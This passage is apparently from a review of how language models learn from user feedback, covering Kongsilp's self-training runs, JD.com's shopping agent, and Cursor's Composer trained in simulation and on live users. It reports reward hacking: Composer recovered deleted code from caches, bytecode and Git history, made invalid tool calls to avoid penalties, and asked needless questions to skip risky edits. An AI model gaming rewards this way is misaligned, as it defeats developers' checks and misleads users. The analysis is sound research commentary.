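Li and colleagues also compared simulated feedback with real feedback. An AI model judged whether the first follow-up to each task concerned the answer, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users' follow-ups met all three criteria in 97.0% of cases, compared with 50.4% for real users. Matching the two sets by type of task barely narrowed the gap. Results from simulated users, such as Jin and colleagues' gains in reasoning, may therefore be hard to reproduce with real users.

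### When users thank a model for failing

Politeness causes a different kind of error. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small Qwen3 models that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In most of the 127 runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped for a simulated user in WebShop, a simulated online store. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the model's score on held-out tasks rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there.

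Models that judged their own work improved almost as fast, but their average score then fell from 55 on day 7 to 27 on day 14. In year-long runs, models that judged themselves but could also read the user's words ended with an average score of 5.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model, the reader, to interpret users' reactions. One version mistook polite goodbyes for approval. In one case, the shopping model bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The reader gave the attempt the maximum score, and the shopping model was trained on it. Such mistakes caused three of five runs to collapse after the first night. The larger, 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the reader's training data also interpreted about half of the politely unhappy messages as approval, even though it had written them.

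An improved reader first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. The share of messages it mistook for success when users had given up or complained politely fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached by models trained on true outcomes. But by day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their training examples were still mostly correct, but they had only about two a day, compared with more than 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether the shortage of examples caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting a model trained on true outcomes to two examples a day.

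The two-week WebShop runs that trained on more failures ended with lower scores. That correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never trained on anything.

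Reading users' replies accurately did not help when the users were mistaken. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test, customers cannot see the database that records whether the agent changed their booking correctly, so they sincerely thanked agents that had failed. Of the conversations that the improved reader accepted, 80% were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of the test tasks before training on the accepted conversations and 4% afterward. Selecting conversations by their true outcomes instead also lowered the score, to 13%, possibly because most of the successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other work.

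Kongsilp advises developers to trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, not to train on unclear reactions, and to add verified outcomes where they exist. The advice seems sound, although the evidence comes from tiny models and simulated users. The WebShop models mostly learned to finish a purchase, which they did in 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes. A large model can already do this, so it would probably not collapse in the same way, but it could still learn mistakes from users who thank it for answers they cannot check.

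### Learning from purchases

Kongsilp also suggests learning from what users do, such as buying a product, because people don't make purchases to be polite. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) combined purchases with follow-up messages, using logs from an AI shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com.

The first step was reinforcement learning on about 6,300 conversations that had ended in a purchase. The model, Qwen3-8B, ranked the available products and received a reward based on where it placed the one the customer had bought. The reward was 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and zero if the product was not in the top ten. A badly formatted answer lost a point.

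The team then trained Qwen on follow-up messages with on-policy distillation, using Qwen as its own teacher. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified each message and wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong. Only the teacher received the message and the explanation. Qwen generated the answers itself, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues' WildChat experiments used old ChatGPT answers.

Of 8,249 usable examples, only 8% were explicit complaints that the assistant had ignored a stated requirement. About two-thirds were new constraints that the assistant could have inferred from the customer's profile or the context. If a conversation ended without a follow-up message, a note on whether the customer had bought anything replaced it.

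The next table shows how often each version ranked the purchased product first, and how often DeepSeek judged that the version's new answer resolved the customer's concern.

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Concern resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | about 55% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Follow-up messages only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then messages | 42.1% | 60.2% |

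The model learned what to recommend from purchases and how to respond from messages, with little overlap between the two. Both results come from logged conversations, whereas Cursor has trained its coding model on interactions with live users. Customers can buy only what they find, so the purchases partly reflect what the old assistant showed them. The reward also doesn't account for returns, so a rewarded purchase may not have satisfied the customer.

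One published example shows the limits of the judge. A customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day, but the original assistant listed several that it marked as arriving the next day. The trained model recommended what appear to be two of the same outfits and told the customer that express delivery was available. DeepSeek, the judge, marked the concern as resolved. If the original delivery dates were right, the customer would not discover the mistake until the next day, after the purchase had counted as a success.

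## Cursor's coding model, trained in simulation and on live users

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its own model, Composer, on a large number of tasks in simulated coding environments. The last stage of training uses implicit feedback from live users, such as whether they keep or delete Composer's code and whether they move on or write back to complain. Cursor turns this feedback into rewards and can release an updated model within hours.

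Cursor published most of the work described below while it was an independent company. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026, according to tbreak. In November, Bonifacic reported that the product is now called Grok Build (*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

### From an open model to a coding specialist

Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor tested several open models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on coding knowledge, on predicting the code in Cursor's own codebase, and on keeping track of a file through many edits. The knowledge questions came from sessions in which earlier Composer models had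 to look something up.

The team then continued Kimi's pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase used 256,000. A brief round of SFT on coding tasks followed. To test whether the extra pre-training helped later stages, the researchers gave three versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward after it.

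### Practice in simulated sessions

For each reinforcement learning task, Composer receives a request and a codebase on a virtual machine that can run a full development environment, including a browser. A copy of Cursor's servers provides the tools the agent has in real use, including those for editing files, running commands and searching the web. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor doesn't buy ready-made environments. GitHub has plenty of projects, and a model can install the software needed to run them.

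Composer attempts each task several times, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. Suppose three attempts produce working programs (reward 1) and one produces a broken program (reward 0). The average is 0.75, so the working programs get +0.25 and the broken one gets −0.75. Some methods then divide these figures by the group's standard deviation, but Cursor does not. If all four programs work but one has slightly worse style, the rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. Division would give +0.58 and −1.73, the same as in the first group, so slightly worse style would be penalized as heavily as a broken program.

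The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. Composer is also rewarded for coding style and clear communication, and penalized for misusing tools, for example by making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The researchers added further rewards when unwanted behaviors appeared during training, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal.

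Effort has a price too:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With made-up values of *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. An unnecessary step is therefore penalized much more on a quick request than on a long one, where a user would hardly notice it.

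Reinforcement learning can improve a model's average performance by concentrating on solutions it already favours, without increasing the number of problems it can solve in several tries. The team found that both measures improved during Composer's training. This is reassuring about its problem-solving, but provides little evidence about whether its code became more uniform in style.

The table shows scores in Cursor's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

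| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual using its own set-up, which removes most of Composer 2's lead on that test. The gain is much larger on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. Its requests are short and vague, and typically need 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. CursorBench is probably closer to real work, but it is also closer to what Cursor trained Composer to do. None of these scores separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra pre-training.

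### Synthetic tasks in Composer 2.5 and later models

As Composer improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, and a model learns very little from a group of attempts that all succeed. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 on the same Kimi base. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for this version and made them harder as training went on. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method, feature deletion. An agent receives a working project with many tests and removes a feature without breaking the rest. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine the reward.

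AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, gives a small example in which the deleted function adds up a shopping cart. The remaining test checks that two items at $12.50 and one at $3.00 come to $28.00. Any code that gives the right totals passes, even if it doesn't resemble the original.

But deletion can leave traces. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover Python type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Robinson reports that during training for a later model, agents looked for the solution in a project's Git history, which records past changes.

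Cursor also changed how it corrects small mistakes, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. It uses self-distillation, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with users' complaints. The teacher receives a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake instead of a complaint.

Users also influence the synthetic tasks. Robinson says that Cursor sorts thumbs ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then uses them, along with A/B tests, to design evaluations and harder training problems. One complaint could therefore lead to many synthetic tasks without being used as a reward.

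The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out that Cursor has not disclosed which model wrote the tasks. It also reports independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding tasks and cost $0.44 per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting scored 67 and cost $4.14 per task.

Cursor trained its next model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on the model in July. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers and agents work together. Cursor also sells access to other companies' models, so those models may have generated some of that text. Engineers specified problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of agents built the environments.

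According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, Grok 4.5 rewrote the SFT examples for the new version, and model-based checks removed the faulty ones. Replacing old examples resembles the experiments in which model collapse was fastest, although those had no such checks and no new tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Cursor doesn't describe training on live users in any of the three announcements, so what role it played in the Grok models is unclear.

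### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the live loop in March 2026. Cursor had first used it for Tab, its autocomplete model. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and the training system updates all the model's weights. Cursor then runs its tests, including CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours, and users receive the new version through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for them.

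Cursor keeps the reward largely secret. Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about an output, and Jackson and colleagues add that part of the reward depends on Composer's edits. The model writes the code and a person who needed it judges it, without a heart model or a rewritten answer in between.

The data has to be nearly on-policy because a user's reaction is evidence about the model version that caused it. Suppose users of Monday's model complain about long explanations, and an update makes them shorter. If the developer keeps training on Monday's complaints, the explanations will keep shrinking after they reach a good length. Jackson and colleagues warn of this kind of over-optimisation.

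In principle, a developer can correct for old data by weighting each session by how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the old one, but the weights soon become unmanageable. If the new model is 0.1% more likely to write each token of a 5,000-token session, it is about 148 times (1.001⁵⁰⁰⁰) as likely to write the whole session. A few sessions with enormous weights could then dominate the update.

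Large batches are necessary because live rewards are noisy. In simulation, Composer can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so the trainer can tell a poor attempt from a hard task. A real user makes a request only once, so if the reward is low, the code may have been bad, the request impossible or the user in a bad mood. Averaging over more sessions reduces this noise, but only with the square root of their number. If half of all sessions succeed, the success rate typically varies by 5 percentage points through luck alone in a batch of 100, and by half a point in a batch of 10,000.

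Staying on-policy also wastes computing power, since chips sit idle while the system waits for users. Users also have to put up with whatever the model tries. Cassano adds that people will not use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. His interview partner, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped run the training, calls the live stage "the cherry on top".

### What the A/B test found

Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, while latency fell by 10.3%. But Cursor is reporting on its own product, and it gives no sample sizes or error bars. It also doesn't say how long an edit must remain in the code to count as kept, or whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

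Chance is probably not the main reason to doubt the increase. If users normally keep 80% of edits and the increase is relative, the new rate is about 81.8%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, Cursor would need around 3,800 independent edits per version, a small number for a company that collects billions of tokens in a few hours.

The meaning of the numbers is less certain, because the share of edits that users keep can rise without any improvement in the code. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which they keep 40%. The overall rate is 80%. If Composer skips half of the hard edits and asks a question instead, the rate rises to 84.4%. Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits in this way, and Cursor does not say whether it ran the A/B test before or after fixing this behavior. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups makes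 this explanation less likely, since users whose work remained undone would presumably complain.

### Two faults in the live reward

Composer's responses often include tool calls, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Because discarded examples brought no negative reward, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

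In a hypothetical example, success earns +1 and failure earns −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and some of that probability shifts to broken calls, which no update discourages. Cursor addressed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If they also earn −1, a real attempt is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

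The second fault was that Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. (Meta's heart reward had the opposite effect.) This fault was subtler because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply.

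Cursor changed the reward and says this stabilised the behaviour, but it does not give the new formula. One possible fix would be to penalise needless questions. With the same rewards for edits as before and no penalty for questions, editing has the higher expected reward only if the chance of success is above 50%. A penalty of 0.4 for a needless question would lower that threshold to 30%. It would be difficult to recognise which questions are needless, and penalising all of them would push the model back towards guessing.

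### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward formula may contain a fault. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain. In simulation, a model that cheats "simply posts a higher score", whereas real users want working code and will object if they don't get it. In their view, each attempted hack therefore helps reveal a fault in the training system.

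Cursor's examples give this only limited support. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and does not attribute the discovery to users' complaints. Monitoring also caught Composer 2.5 recovering the function signature and decompiling the bytecode in simulated tasks, so cheating in simulation can be detected too. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but both hacks happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

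The argument is strongest for faults that users can see. Someone who asks for a working button will notice if it does nothing. But suppose Composer writes a login form that works but also lets an attacker read the customer database. The user tries the form and keeps the code. Composer gets feedback on most edits within an hour, while the break-in may come months later. If users keep 92% of careless edits and 90% of more careful ones, perhaps because the careless code is shorter, a reward based on kept edits favours the careless style, however many security holes it contains.

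Programmers can read the code, unlike the simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment, who thanked agents for booking changes that had failed, but they have less reason to read it closely as agents take over longer tasks. Cursor expects feedback on such tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. This should help with faults that appear when the whole program runs, but do little about those that stay hidden for months. A simulated task could penalise the model for the login form immediately, provided someone had included a security test.

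As a further safeguard, every live update has to pass CursorBench. Robinson says Cursor keeps the codebase behind most of the benchmark's tasks out of training. But Cursor admits that an earlier copy accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size on the test. Cursor has removed the data for future models.

### Are people harder to simulate than computers?

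Cursor's other argument for live training is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A virtual machine can run the same software as a real one, and a test suite gives much the same result on both. But Cassano says the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

Wu and Khatua's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* reports an experiment from HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains models to imitate users. One simulator trained on about 10,000 real comments on Reddit posts and another on 10,000 comments written by a model, with the same algorithm and computing power. The reward was BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning a generated comment is to the one in the data. The score rose steadily for the simulator trained on synthetic comments but barely moved for the one trained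 on real comments.

The researchers then used Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either set, to measure how predictable the comments were. Synthetic comments from GPT-4o-mini fell in the same narrow, high-probability range as Qwen's own, while the real comments were less probable and their probabilities varied far more. When a post asked whether politics on social media was ruining people's lives, the synthetic replies agreed or disagreed for similar reasons. Real people also mocked the question or objected that ignoring politics is a privilege.

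The second simulator may have learned something about people even though its reward stayed flat. If real replies to a post fall equally into five kinds, even a perfect simulator will produce the same kind as the one recorded reply only 20% of the time. If synthetic replies are nearly all of one kind, matching them is easy. The experiment is good evidence that real replies are harder to predict, which supports Cursor's claim, but Wu and Khatua did not test simulated computers or coding sessions. A programmer whose build has just failed has fewer plausible replies than a Reddit user responding to a post about politics.

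A more relevant finding, from Li, Pan and colleagues, is that real users' follow-up messages to a chatbot were clear enough to act on much less often than simulated ones. A coding model that practised only with simulated users might therefore be poorly prepared for a message such as "still broken". Wu and Khatua suggest using a small amount of real data to generate more realistic synthetic replies. Cursor has plenty of real sessions to start from, and a simulated user could respond to 16 attempts at the same request, whereas few programmers would agree to.
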